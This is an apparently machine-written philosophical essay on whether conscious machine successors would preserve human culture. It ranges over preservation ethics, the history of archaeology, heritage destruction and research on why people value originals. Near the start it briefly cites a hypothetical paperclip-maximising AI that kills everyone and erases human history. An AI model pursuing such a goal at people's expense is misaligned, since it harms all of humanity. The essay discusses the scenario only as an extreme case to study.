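# Would conscious machine successors value human culture, and should our concern centre on humans?

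## What the question asks

Some philosophers, technologists and AI researchers think that artificial minds may one day take over from humanity as the main shapers of the future. A being or society that does so is a successor, whether or not any humans survive alongside it. Some writers call successors machine descendants, because people would have made them and they would have learned from people. Reactions range from dread to successionism, the view that humanity should welcome its replacement by superior artificial minds or even bring it about. Leaders of the technology industry are divided too. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, once accused Elon Musk of speciesism, meaning that Musk gave some beings less weight merely because of their species. People disagree about what successors would do with the things humans leave behind, and about how much successors would matter compared with human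 descendants.

Imagine a society of conscious machines some centuries from now, when no humans remain. One of its cities has a museum that humans built, which holds a flint hand axe, a violin, a child's school notebook, a few thousand paintings, and the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The building needs power, dry air and repairs, and it takes up room that the machines could fill with computers. These demands are small, but every year somebody has to decide whether to keep meeting them.

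The blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) tells two stories that mark the extremes. In the happy one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human forebears fondly and make art of their own. In the grim one, a machine that wants only paperclips kills everyone and erases all records of human history, because they are made of atoms it can turn into paperclips. The museum case falls somewhere in between, since its owners have other uses for the floor space but are neither hostile to humans nor obsessed with paperclips.

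The upkeep matters because keeping something for free is weak evidence of valuing it. Matthes (2016), in *The ethics of historic preservation*, quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who found it hard to see what it would mean for people to value things but in general see no reason to preserve them. Matthes adds that resources for preservation are limited, so somebody has to choose what to keep. A society that pays for the museum instead of more computers is making that choice.

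### Three questions about the museum

Whether conscious machine successors would value human culture is a question of prediction, and our preferences have no bearing on the answer. Answering it requires evidence about how minds come to care about things and about what goes into making a machine mind.

If conscious machines succeeded us and valued human culture, would that be good, and for whom? Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, compares a person with a painting. You have a duty not to destroy a person needlessly, partly for the sake of those who love her but also for her own sake. You may also have a duty not to destroy a painting, but only for the sake of people who care about it. If the people are gone but the machines enjoy the paintings, keeping them is good for the machines. If no machine cares about the paintings, Sebo's comparison leaves nobody for whose sake they should be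 kept, unless the wishes of the dead still count.

If machine successors preserve human culture, perhaps the people who benefit are those alive now. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter from an impersonal standpoint when humanity disappears. He thinks people reasonably want, from their own standpoint, successors who will think about them and their work after they are gone. That would make a well-kept museum of human culture good from our standpoint, though not necessarily from an impersonal one.

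The second part of the question is whether people today should care as much about conscious machine successors as about human descendants. This is a moral question, and whether the machines would preserve human culture doesn't answer it. A grandson who sells the family piano still deserves his grandmother's concern. Even if a robot with no inner life kept every violin in tune for a thousand years, on most views nobody would owe it anything for its own sake.

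Establishing that the machines matter morally also leaves open whether we may favour humans. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a parent has two separate reasons not to kill his own child. The child's moral standing gives him one reason, which everyone else has too, including intelligent Martians. Being the parent gives him the other. So even if a machine and a human great-grandchild had exactly the same standing, it would remain open whether we may do more for the great-grandchild. Someone who believes in impartial concern, which gives equal weight to equal interests whoever has them, will say no. Someone who defends partiality, which gives extra weight to those with whom one has a particular relationship, may say yes, but then has to explain why being human is the right kind of relationship. One could also claim such a relationship with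 both humans and the machines, since we would have made the machines.

### Three ways to value a hand axe

"Value" covers several attitudes, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what the owner would accept in exchange.

Somebody might value the hand axe because it cuts, in which case anything that cuts as well could replace it, and machines with lasers would have little need of it. They might value it as information, because the scars on the stone record how its maker struck it and what the maker's hands could do. A good enough scan could then replace it. Or they might value it for its own sake, as part of their own history, and then nothing could replace it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Matthes quotes, felt this way about an eraser he had kept throughout his career, though it had gone dingy and lost its corners. He said, "I want my eraser, with its history," and would have hated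 to lose it even for a replacement of precisely the same shape and colour.

A machine could consistently have the first two attitudes without the third. Followers of David Hume hold that knowledge alone never dictates what a mind should want, so a very intelligent machine might want almost anything. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) points out that even they agree every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps with any goal. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about the paperclip machine, which will study physics to build better paperclip machinery. Machines with no attachment to humans would therefore have some reason to study the museum, which holds data on how evolved minds behave, how civilizations fail, and where the machines themselves came from. They could read every page in it and play the violin beautifully, and still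 not care what happened to the notebook once they had scanned it.

Even if machines preserved human artefacts for a thousand years, that wouldn't prove they valued them for their own sake. They might want only the information, and keep the originals in case a later instrument could read what a scan had missed, as a cautious archivist would. It would be more telling to offer to replace an original with a perfect replica and see whether the machines objected.

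The way machine successors repair things might also show what they value. Matthes reports the art historian Alois Riegl's distinction between historical value, which rests on knowledge of what happened, and age value, which rests on feeling and on the look of wear. A curator who cares about historical value may restore the violin, while one who cares about age value leaves the cracks alone. We can easily imagine a machine that knows the violin's history but feels nothing about its cracks. Matthes thinks the distinction is too blunt, though, because bare facts about the past, especially about injustice, also move people.

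Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have final value (value for its own sake) because of its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists favourite examples such as a rare stamp, gorgeously enamelled frying pans and Lincoln's pen. Shelly Kagan, who gave the pen example, suggests that the world is richer for the pen's existence because of how it was once used, even though that use ended long ago.

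Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks the pen can't have value for its own sake. If it did, it would be because the pen once helped to bring about an outcome, and this role matters only because the outcome was good. The pen's value would then come from the value of something else, which every account of final value offered by Kagan's side rules out. Tucker prefers to say that the pen has sentimental value.

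This dispute hardly matters for predicting what machines would do, since Cohen clung to his eraser whichever side is right. It matters more for judging whether it would be good for machines to keep what humans leave behind. If Kagan is right, a curator who melts down the pen makes the world worse even if nobody minds. If the pen's value is sentimental, it is less clear what would be lost by melting it down once nobody is attached to it.

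Heritage is what a group inherits from the past and values as part of its own story, so the question is also whether machines could be heirs to human culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018) raises a similar problem about modern Egypt, which claims the art of ancient Egypt despite profound differences between the two cultures. One reply is that the cultures need not be the same, as long as an overlapping chain of practices, norms and beliefs connects them. Machines that learned from human writing might point to such a chain, though whether they would feel like heirs is a separate question.

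### Human beings and human culture

Human-centred concern means giving special moral weight to human beings, or to what humans value, because they are human. This definition covers two different concerns. You can care about human beings and want them to live, not to suffer, and to grow in number, or you can care about human culture, including beliefs and practices as well as objects, and want it to continue whoever carries it. The two usually go together because so far only humans have carried human culture.

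Protecting people and protecting heritage can already conflict in war. A commander may have to risk soldiers' lives to save a temple. People who want armies to protect ancient sites often say that the two aims are two sides of the same coin, a claim that Matthes (2018) examines in *Saving Lives or Saving Stones?*. The philosophers Helen Frowe and Derek Matravers call it "profoundly mistaken" because it hides a real conflict between the aims. In the museum scene, the heritage is safe but there are no people left to protect.

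Writers on extinction have had to draw similar distinctions, partly because, as *‘Humanity’* notes, philosophers use that word in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The museum's builders are extinct in the first sense but not the second.

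Whether conscious machines succeed us affects which reasons we have to regret human extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring suffering or death to existing people, and cause psychological traumas. If conscious, reasoning machines carry on, rational life and civilization mostly survive, but the other three reasons still apply. Finneron-Burns argues that on a contractualist view, which tests conduct by whether it could be justified to each person it affects, only the harms to existing people count.

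Whether humans survive and whether their culture survives are separate facts, so there are four combinations.

| Outcome | What it might look like | Who regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive, culture survives | People live alongside the machines and still read, sing and argue | Neither side |
| Humans survive, culture is lost | Healthy, comfortable people who know nothing made before their own time | Those who care about human culture |
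| Humans are gone, culture survives | The machines keep the museum open and play the violin | Those who care about human beings |
| Humans are gone, culture is lost | The machines clear the building for computers | Both sides |

The table simplifies the attitudes it sorts. Someone who cares only about human beings may still regret the loss of their culture if living without it makes their lives worse. How humans disappeared also matters, but the table puts a population that dwindled peacefully over centuries in the same row as one that machines killed. And it isn't obvious that a culture survives in a museum, which can hold a violin but not the habit of teaching children to play it. Matthes cites the environmental philosophers John O'Neill, Alan Holland and Andrew Light, who warn that conservation can stifle change and turn a living world into a museum piece. By that standard, machines that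 let the existing paintings rot but continued to paint might do more for human culture than careful curators would.

Someone with purely impartial concern would also want to know how well the machines were doing. They could consider a world without humans or human culture a good one if the lives in it went well.

### Consciousness and moral standing

The question assumes that the machine successors are conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines being conscious as having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be you. The sting when you pinch your hand is conscious, but the processing your visual system uses to extract a shape from the light on your retina is not.

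The usual argument from consciousness to moral standing is based on interests. We can owe something to a being for its own sake only if things can go well or badly for it, which requires a point of view from which they are good or bad. Strictly, this requires sentience, which is consciousness that includes states that feel good or bad. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues instead that a machine with no experiences could in principle be a person, provided it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities that John Rawls thought made someone a full member of political society. The paper also says that today's systems lack these capacities and that most writers on the subject tie moral standing to sentience.

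Experts disagree about whether machines can be conscious, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes this to a deeper disagreement about what consciousness depends on. Silicon systems may be capable of consciousness if it depends on how a system processes information, but they may never be if it depends on the biology of living bodies. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience. The median answers were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 65% chance that one will have been built by 2100, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who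 take the idea seriously. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and found a similar median of 70% by 2100. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed.

If the skeptics about machine consciousness are right, machine successors would not experience the human culture they kept, and on the usual view there would be nobody there for us to care about. Most of the dispute about successors starts from the assumption that they are conscious, so we will assume from here on, for the sake of argument, that they are and that things can feel good or bad to them.

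## How people came to value prehistoric tools and ancestral monuments

If conscious machines ever look after human things, the nearest precedent is how people have treated the tools and monuments of those who lived before them. Museums now keep flint tools left in the mud beside a lake more than 300,000 years ago. But people have valued such flints as the work of prehistoric makers for only about 160 years, and they have also quarried, burned and dynamited much of what earlier generations left behind.

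### From thunderstones to tools

A hand axe is a piece of flint or similar stone, often almond-shaped, with flakes struck off both faces. Early humans made them from roughly 1.6 million to 100,000 years ago. People in late medieval France called them thunderstones and believed that lightning produced them where it struck.

People could prize prehistoric tools without knowing that humans had made them. Around 1455 Jean Fouquet painted Saint Stephen, whom a mob had stoned to death, holding a book with a jagged stone on top. Two researchers, Key and Clark, compared the stone's shape, colour and surface with those of hand axes from the part of northern France where Fouquet worked. Archaeology's *Portrait of an Ancient Ax* reports their conclusion that Fouquet very probably painted a real hand axe. In many parts of Europe people kept such tools, known as thunderstones, at home to ward off lightning.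 Someone who saw only how carefully they kept the stones might have wrongly concluded that they were honouring their ancestors' work.

Scholars gave up the lightning theory gradually. *The meaning of ceraunia* (2002), a history named after the scholarly term for thunderstones, dates the first recognition of prehistoric stone artefacts to the seventeenth century and the first systematic collecting and classifying of them to the eighteenth. People who recognised the stones as human work still did not know how old they were. In the 1670s the London apothecary John Conyers found a hand axe near some elephant bones in Gray's Inn Lane. His friend John Bagford later argued that an ancient Briton must have used it to fight one of the emperor Claudius's elephants.

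In 1797 John Frere, a country gentleman, wrote to the Society of Antiquaries in London about flints that brickmakers were digging out of a clay pit at Hoxne in Suffolk. His letter, which Hoxne History reproduces in full, mostly describes the layers of earth in the pit. Under a foot and a half of soil lay seven and a half feet of clay, then a foot of sand with shells in it, then two feet of gravel containing the flints, five or six to the square yard. The sand had also contained the enormous jawbone of an unknown animal. There were so many flints that Frere thought people had made them there. The brickmaker told Frere he had emptied baskets of them into the ruts of the nearby road before he learned that anyone found them curious.

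Frere thought the flints were weapons made by people without metals. *John Frere Discovers Prehistoric Tools in England* explains that his fellow antiquaries already believed only such people would make stone tools. More radically, he was tempted to assign the flints to a period "even beyond that of the present world", which his readers would have taken to mean a time before the earth's plants, animals and landscape looked as they do now. Many of them believed that God had created the earth in 4004 BC.

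The Society of Antiquaries of London thanked Frere for his "curious and most interesting communication", printed it in 1800 and kept five of his flints. Almost nobody took any notice of it for the next sixty years, although at least one of the Hoxne tools was on view in the British Museum, according to Linda Hall Library's *John Frere*. In *Pointed handaxe from Hoxne, Suffolk*, the Society now credits the letter with popularising the argument that such tools were not thunderbolts, which seems to overstate its influence.

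The evidence that changed people's minds came from France, where Jacques Boucher de Perthes had been collecting similar tools at Abbeville. In 1859 the archaeologist John Evans and the geologist Joseph Prestwich visited and became convinced that the tools came from deep, undisturbed deposits. Soon after his return, Evans was waiting for friends at the Society of Antiquaries when he noticed three or four unlabelled implements in a display case, just like the ones from Abbeville. He traced them to Frere's letter and visited Hoxne, and that same year Prestwich told the Royal Society that Frere had been right. By 1863 the geologist Charles Lyell was praising Frere's "remarkable paper" in *Flint Implements in a Freshwater Deposit at Hoxne in Suffolk*, a passage of his book on human antiquity.

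In those sixty years, only people's beliefs about the makers of the flints had changed. Evans could recognise the flints because the Society had kept them without understanding their importance, which took little more than some space in a cabinet. Nobody will ever examine the ones the brickmaker used to mend a road.

### Paintings that looked too good

Scholars who accepted that humans had lived alongside extinct animals could still think little of those humans. In 1879 Marcelino Sanz de Sautuola, a Spanish landowner, was searching the floor of the Altamira cave for stone tools when his young daughter María looked up and saw bison painted on the ceiling. He published the paintings the following year as the work of Old Stone Age people, and most leading prehistorians refused to believe him. They doubted that people with stone tools could paint so well, and Émile Cartailhac, one of the most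 eminent prehistorians in France, suspected a hoax. Sautuola died in 1888, still under suspicion. Explorers then found ancient engravings and paintings in several French caves, and in 1902 Cartailhac published an apology titled "Mea culpa d'un sceptique".

Before people could treasure prehistoric tools or ancestral monuments, they had to think better of the makers. Machines that had learned from human libraries would know from the start who made our things and how, so they wouldn't have this particular excuse for neglecting those things.

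Many makers of the objects we now treasure did not belong to our species. The Hoxne flints are about 370,000 years old, older than any known fossil of *Homo sapiens*. The National Museum of Slovenia exhibits a pierced bear bone as a Neanderthal flute, although some researchers think a carnivore's teeth made the holes. In 2026 archaeologists described more than 200 hand axes found in the Sakhnin Valley in Israel, many of which, unusually, contain fossils or geodes. The makers were probably *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. According to Live Science's *Homo erectus' tools include stunning geodes and fossils*, the archaeologists think the makers saw some cosmic significance in these stones, while others want more evidence. If the archaeologists are right, valuing certain objects beyond their usefulness may be older than our species.

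Descent may explain little of why people value these objects. Neanderthals contributed around 2% of the DNA of people whose ancestry lies outside Africa, and visitors to the bear bone are unlikely to care about that 2%. Spennemann (2007), in *A Line in the Sand?*, argues that heritage managers should also recognise the tools of chimpanzees, which are our cousins rather than our ancestors, and start thinking about what to do with the artefacts of the first self-reflecting robots. But Spennemann wants people to recognise the chimpanzees' tools as evidence of human evolution. We may care about Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* for a similar reason, because they belong to the story of how we came to exist. Humans would have a place in the machines' story too, because the machines would not exist without us.

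### Ruins as quarries and as targets

For much of history, people normally took apart old buildings that nobody needed. Builders in medieval and Renaissance Rome carted stone away from the Colosseum, and lime burners fed marble statues into their kilns. In Egypt, builders stripped most of the smooth white casing from the Great Pyramid and used it in Cairo. At Avebury in England, eighteenth-century villagers heated the standing stones of a prehistoric circle with fires, cracked them with cold water, and built houses with the pieces.

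Many of the people who took stone from ruins were probably descendants of the original builders, so ancestry did not protect the buildings. Most of them bore the ruins no ill will, but cut stone was expensive and the ruins were a ready supply. Machines that wanted a museum's floor space for computers would be in roughly the same position. We tend to underestimate how often our forebears chose to reuse the stone rather than preserve the building, because museum visitors see what survived and not what was burned in kilns.

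Others have destroyed heritage because of what it meant. Buddhists had carved two giant standing figures, the taller about 55 metres high, into a cliff at Bamiyan in Afghanistan. In 1999 the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, ordered their protection and observed that the country had no Buddhists left to worship them. Early in 2001 he changed his mind, and that March his men blew up the figures. In 2015 the Islamic State demolished two great temples and a monumental arch at Palmyra in Syria, and murdered Khaled al-Asaad, the archaeologist who had looked after the ruins for decades. These men clearly understood that the objects carried meaning. A mind that understands human culture thoroughly may still be hostile to it, so understanding alone is poor evidence that a successor would preserve anything.

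Courts have begun to treat such destruction as a serious crime. Islamist fighters occupied Timbuktu in Mali in 2012, and Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, a religious scholar from the region, ran their morality brigade. He first advised against destroying the mausoleums of the town's Muslim saints because it would damage relations with the residents. When his superiors ordered it anyway, he organised the attacks and took part in some. In 2016 he pleaded guilty at the International Criminal Court, which convicted him of attacking ten religious and historic buildings and sentenced him to nine years in prison. It was the court's first case to deal only with heritage. The judges later awarded 2.7 million euros in reparations, mostly for the people of Timbuktu, with one symbolic euro for Mali and another for UNESCO on behalf of the international community.

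The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of arguing that heritage has universal value, and so that the international community has a claim to a mausoleum in Timbuktu. According to the first, each culture is part of a single human culture, and everybody has a stake in it simply by being human. According to the second, people can have many different grounds for valuing a culture, including ancestry, citizenship, geography and study, and nearly everyone has at least one of them. Only the second argument could apply to a machine, which could study the mausoleum as well as anyone but could not claim a stake as a fellow human.

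Even people who love heritage can have good reasons to let some of it go. Helen Frowe and Derek Matravers, who object to treating lives and heritage as one cause, think it can be wrong even to repair a damaged site if living people need the money more. The British writer Harold Nicolson took the opposite extreme. He declared in 1944 that he would let his own sons die to save St Mark's in Venice, on the principle that the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable.

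### Why keep old things at all?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing simply because it already exists. He distinguished this from his attachment to his eraser, which he called personal valuing because it depended on the eraser's relation to him. Particular valuing, as he called it, means caring about a good thing as the thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it, even without any special relation to it. If you could scrape the pigment off a good painting and use it to make a better one, Cohen thought you would have a reason not to, even if the original were five minutes old. The reason need not be decisive. He said somebody could think it right to demolish a fine building to make way for the greatest building ever, and still be distraught at the loss.

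If Cohen is right, his argument applies to any mind that can respond to reasons, because it doesn't appeal to descent or to how humans happen to feel. But things can have particular value whoever made them. The machines would have a reason to keep a violin, and the same sort of reason not to demolish a fine machine-made building to make room for a violin museum.

In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) doubts that particular value explains anything. One umbrella is as distinct from another as one painting is from another, so why should only things with intrinsic value be irreplaceable? Cohen seems to have drawn the line there because it matches our intuitions. Some intrinsically valuable things are also easy to replace. If a child runs off with the wild flowers you have just picked, you can pick another handful from the same field and be no worse off. An ugly bracelet from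 a friend, meanwhile, may be irreplaceable despite having no intrinsic value. Cohen could count the bracelet as a case of personal valuing, but that would not account for antiquities unconnected to one's own life. I find the flowers the most damaging example, because they are the kind of thing we should want to preserve under Cohen's theory.

Matthes also denies that irreplaceability is what makes historical things special. Suppose your grandfather's ring split in two like a cell, so that both rings had touched his hand and shared his history. Each could now replace the other, yet you would still treasure them for their past. Conversely, the last umbrella in the world would be irreplaceable, but people would value it for keeping off the rain. According to Matthes, old things connect us with the past in a way that nothing else can. Nobody can visit eighteenth-century America, but the desk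 at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there. People can value old things for this reason without being descended from those who made or used them, and in *Engaging with the Past* Matthes questions the common assumption that we should value old things only if we have a personal stake in their history. But the reason applies only to a mind that wants contact with the past, not just information about it.

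Carolyn Korsmeyer, in *Things: In Touch with the Past*, gives more weight to physical closeness and touch. Being within reach of the real thing can produce a thrill or a small shiver of awe, and touching it seems to put us in remote contact with everyone else who touched it. A review of *Things* in The Philosophers' Magazine notes the worry that this is magical thinking, as if some quality of a famous owner had passed into the object. Korsmeyer replies that genuine things embody the past and so have cognitive, ethical and aesthetic value. *The Vanity of Small Differences* adds that such responses to art need not be irrational even if they have magical roots.

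Thomas (2021), in *Authenticity and Contact Value*, finds two difficulties with Korsmeyer's emphasis on genuineness and touch. People value Hemingway's typewriter because it belonged to Hemingway, and calling it "genuine" only confirms that it did. When a meteor broke up over Chelyabinsk in Russia, people rushed to collect fragments that no human had touched. Thomas concludes that an object can put us in touch with almost anything, including people, events and ideals, through its causes, its use or what it symbolises. The contact is valuable to us if we want it, usually because we already admire or love what the object connects us to. This account is easy to extend to other minds. A machine that admired the Wright brothers would have a reason to want their aeroplane, but the account does not explain why it would admire them.

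Samuel Scheffler's essay *The Normativity of Tradition* is about practices more than objects. We can return to a place but not to a time, and Scheffler thinks that personal routines help us feel at home in time despite this. Traditions do something similar on a larger scale, by making each of us part of something that began before we were born and may continue after we die. Of all the reasons in this section, this one comes closest to depending on descent, but traditions are passed on through teaching and practice, so an adopted child can inherit one as fully as anyone. It also depends heavily on human psychology, since a being that did not age, or that could replay its past in perfect detail, might always feel at home in time.

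### Originals and perfect copies

Psychologists have tested whether people care about an object's history by offering them copies that are identical in every other way. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed able to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice slipped in a replica. The children were less willing to accept a copy of the toy or blanket they slept with than a copy of another favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their special object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

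Hood and Bloom then put a metal goblet in the machine. When they told six-year-olds that it was special because it was silver, the children valued the copy just as much, but when they said it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, the children tended to value the original more. The children were not related to the Queen, so descent can't explain the difference. They were also too young to know much about the antiques market, which suggests that the tendency appears early, though not necessarily that it is innate.

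George Newman and Bloom ran five experiments to find out why adults value originals, published as *Art and authenticity* (2012). Jarrett (2012) describes two of them in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values, while those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy much less and the original more. In the other experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done most of the work, but this made far less difference for the furniture.

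Newman (2013) concludes in *The duality of art* that people treat an artwork as an extension of the artist's mind and body. This may explain why crowds gather around a Picasso, but it explains less about why people value hand axes, which are tools whose makers are unknown.

*Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to the case of the hand axe because it included objects valuable for their distant origins. The researchers asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies. Each person considered a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock, then rated the original and the copy. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine estimated price, the wish to own the object and whether it belongs in a museum.

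| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Both groups clearly preferred the original bone and rock, with no significant difference between the countries. The American preference for the original was much stronger for the painting and the sweater. The Indian respondents may have cared less about Kennedy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 609 new people and a sweater from each person's favourite living celebrity. This time the Indian respondents valued the original sweater more than the copy, but the gap between the countries remained. Gjersoe and colleagues attribute this gap to American individualism, although they did not measure their respondents'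 individualism.

The dinosaur bone and the moon rock show that people can value an original that no human made or owned and that has no connection to their ancestors. The sweater shows that attachment to the relics of individual people varies between human cultures. If growing up in another country can weaken that attachment, we can't assume that every conscious mind would have it. All the participants were also answering questions about imaginary machines, and none had to pay for the original or give up space to store it.

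### What the human record can predict

People often take an interest in the relics of a different and less capable species, so it is false that no mind would. This is much weaker evidence about what other minds would probably do, because Romans, Afghans and Suffolk brickmakers all shared the same evolved brain, depended on adults as children and expected to die. For a question about minds in general, they are closer to a single test than to many separate ones. Even among people the results were mixed, since some guarded the ruins and others burned them for lime.

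How much we can learn about machines from the record therefore depends on which human traits they would share, which depends on how people make them. The philosophers' arguments can't show what machines would do. If Cohen is right, machines would have a reason to keep our things, but the builders who stripped the Colosseum for its stone did so despite having the same reason to preserve it.

The number of objects makes the comparison even less encouraging. We cherish hand axes partly because so little else survives from the people who made them. Machine successors would inherit billions of human objects, most of them recent and many nearly identical, along with detailed records of what they were for. People with that many things throw most of them away. If successors treated our belongings as we treat our own, they would probably keep hand axes and violins but might well discard school notebooks.

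## What a machine would need in order to value a heritage

Dirk Spennemann, a heritage scholar in Australia, has been writing about which human traits a machine would have to share before it could value the past as some people do. He began in 2007 with three papers, including *On the Cultural Heritage of Robots* and *Of Great Apes and Robots*. He worried that too many valuable places had disappeared because nobody recognised their value in time, and he didn't want the same to happen to the things that robots would make. In that scenario humans curate what machines have made, which reverses the roles in our museum scene.

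Spennemann returned to the subject after chatbots and image generators became popular. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Agency and the Future of Cultural Heritage* (2024) considers texts and pictures that AI systems produce about the past, such as reconstructions of ruined sites. The more speculative ones may be heritage in their own right, and he asks whether they would then be human or AI heritage. The answer depends partly on whether a machine can have a heritage. The paper gives six conditions that an individual must meet to have one, and a seventh that it would ideally meet.

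### Spennemann's conditions

The individual must be sentient, able to feel sensations and emotions, and aware of both itself and the world outside it. We have already assumed this about the successors. The requirement is sensible, because a climate-controlled vault can keep a violin in good condition without valuing it. But sentience alone isn't enough for valuing a heritage, since mice are probably sentient too.

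The individual must also show at least traces of culture, which Spennemann defines as behaviour or skills passed down the generations and learned from its own kind. These must not be fully explained by genes, by surroundings or, in a machine's case, by algorithms that humans designed. On a strict reading, this definition excludes the culture that machines are most likely to get from us, because a machine that learned to read music from human books didn't learn it from other machines. A machine would meet the definition once older machines taught younger ones something, but what they taught might have nothing to do with humans.

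Machines may well be able to build up a culture of this sort. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes populations of language-model agents that built institutions, wrote down norms and reused artefacts, provided that the population stayed viable, the agents didn't have too much to process, the artefacts remained available as a shared memory, and the struggle to survive left some room for creativity. Scale, intelligence and creativity were not enough by themselves. The agents' models had learned from human writing, so the experiments don't show whether machines would develop a culture from nothing, but they do suggest that a society of machines could accumulate a past of its own to look after.

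IAI's *The culture of bees and the AI apocalypse* defines culture more loosely, as information that passes between individuals or groups and reproduces a behavioural trait, whether in "humans, bees, or bots". A machine that learned from human books would have culture in this sense from the start. But bees have it too, and nobody expects them to preserve old honeycomb out of respect for earlier generations. The article considers the objection that New York pizza means far more to people than its recipe, and compares information to cellulose, which mosses and redwoods both need. That seems right but incomplete, since people build museums because of what their culture means to them.

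Heritage concerns what the past means now, so Spennemann also requires a machine to understand past and future, and what it is to exist in the present. A machine can easily know the date, but it is less clear what being in the present means for a mind that can stop for a century and restart from a backup. If a machine last ran when the museum's school notebook was new and restarted a hundred years later, it would know how much time had passed, but the notebook might still seem like something from last week.

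Spennemann asks for only modest foresight. The individual must grasp that what it does, or fails to do, may have consequences in the near future. Somebody who doesn't expect damp to warp a violin won't keep it dry. Valuing a thing may not require foresight, though, since a person with advanced dementia may treasure a photograph without being able to plan for its safety. Foresight also makes it easier to see what must be given up to keep things. In *Beyond "Preserving the Past for the Future"* (2011), Spennemann complains that governments constantly make heritage managers justify the money, the time and the lost chances for development. A machine with excellent foresight could calculate how much computing it was giving up to keep the notebook.

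Identity is the most demanding condition. The individual must know itself as someone shaped by a family, a community, an education, a political system and a history. Machines don't obviously have families, and it may be unclear where one machine ends and another begins. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the question of which entity would be the person if a system such as GPT-4 qualified as one, given that exact copies of it can run in parallel. If ten thousand copies remember the same education, we could count one heir to it or ten thousand. This may matter less than it seems, because heritage usually belongs to groups, and the copies could share a history whether they count as one individual or many. But knowing where you come from doesn't make you fond of it, since people can understand precisely how a school formed them and still be glad to see it demolished.

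The last of Spennemann's strict conditions is a grasp of values, which a machine could have in either of two ways. It could feel nostalgia or solastalgia, which is distress at seeing one's home environment change. Or it could understand that values are shifting, relative constructs that people project onto actions and things. An anthropologist has this second kind of grasp when she explains why villagers revere a shrine that she does not revere herself. *Machine anthropology or will robots talk about us behind our back?* describes a possible future in which AI studies humanity in much the same way, as an object of analysis. A machine with only this understanding could explain why people loved their violins and still destroy them. Nostalgia would lead a machine to value our things only if it felt nostalgic for them, and it might instead feel nostalgic for parts of its own past, such as its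 first data centre.

Spennemann says the individual should ideally be able to come up with creative or research ideas, but he doesn't require this. He is right not to, because many people who love paintings can't paint. Creative people also aren't especially reliable guardians of old work. Architects, for example, have demolished many buildings to make room for their own.

Not all of these conditions are necessary for valuing old things in general, since someone can be moved by a moon rock without sharing a culture or a history with it. Culture and identity are necessary only for valuing heritage, which has to come from the group's own past. But none of the seven conditions refers to human beings, so machines could meet them all by lovingly maintaining a museum of early robots, even if they kept none of our paintings.

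### Would successors have any use for art?

Much of what humans would leave behind is art, and a machine might be indifferent to art of any kind. In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Kanad Chakrabarti (2023) asks whether a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than ours) could be a "Good Successor" that makes and enjoys art. He assumes that a universe containing only industry, economic optimisation and colonisation would not be valuable, and proposes that art could add value. He also asks whether the machines would find art worthwhile by their own standards.

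Chakrabarti traces human art to several interrelated things that helped our ancestors survive and breed. We look for colour, pattern, symmetry and novelty, and our brains reward us when we find them. Showing off their dexterity may have helped our ancestors attract mates. Pictures and carvings gave ideas a durable form, which helped groups teach their young and stay together. Making things also gives people catharsis and a sense of connection with others.

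Little of this would obviously apply to a superintelligence. It would presumably not reproduce sexually or spend a long childhood being taught by its elders. Chakrabarti thinks the loss of communication is a more fundamental difference. A singleton, one mind with no others near it, might have nobody to address. Several superintelligences with similar designs could predict one another accurately, and might even open their source code to each other to avoid conflict. Human art is ambiguous, and Chakrabarti thinks this is why such different people can enjoy the same work. Minds that could inspect each other directly would have less reason to communicate by hints.

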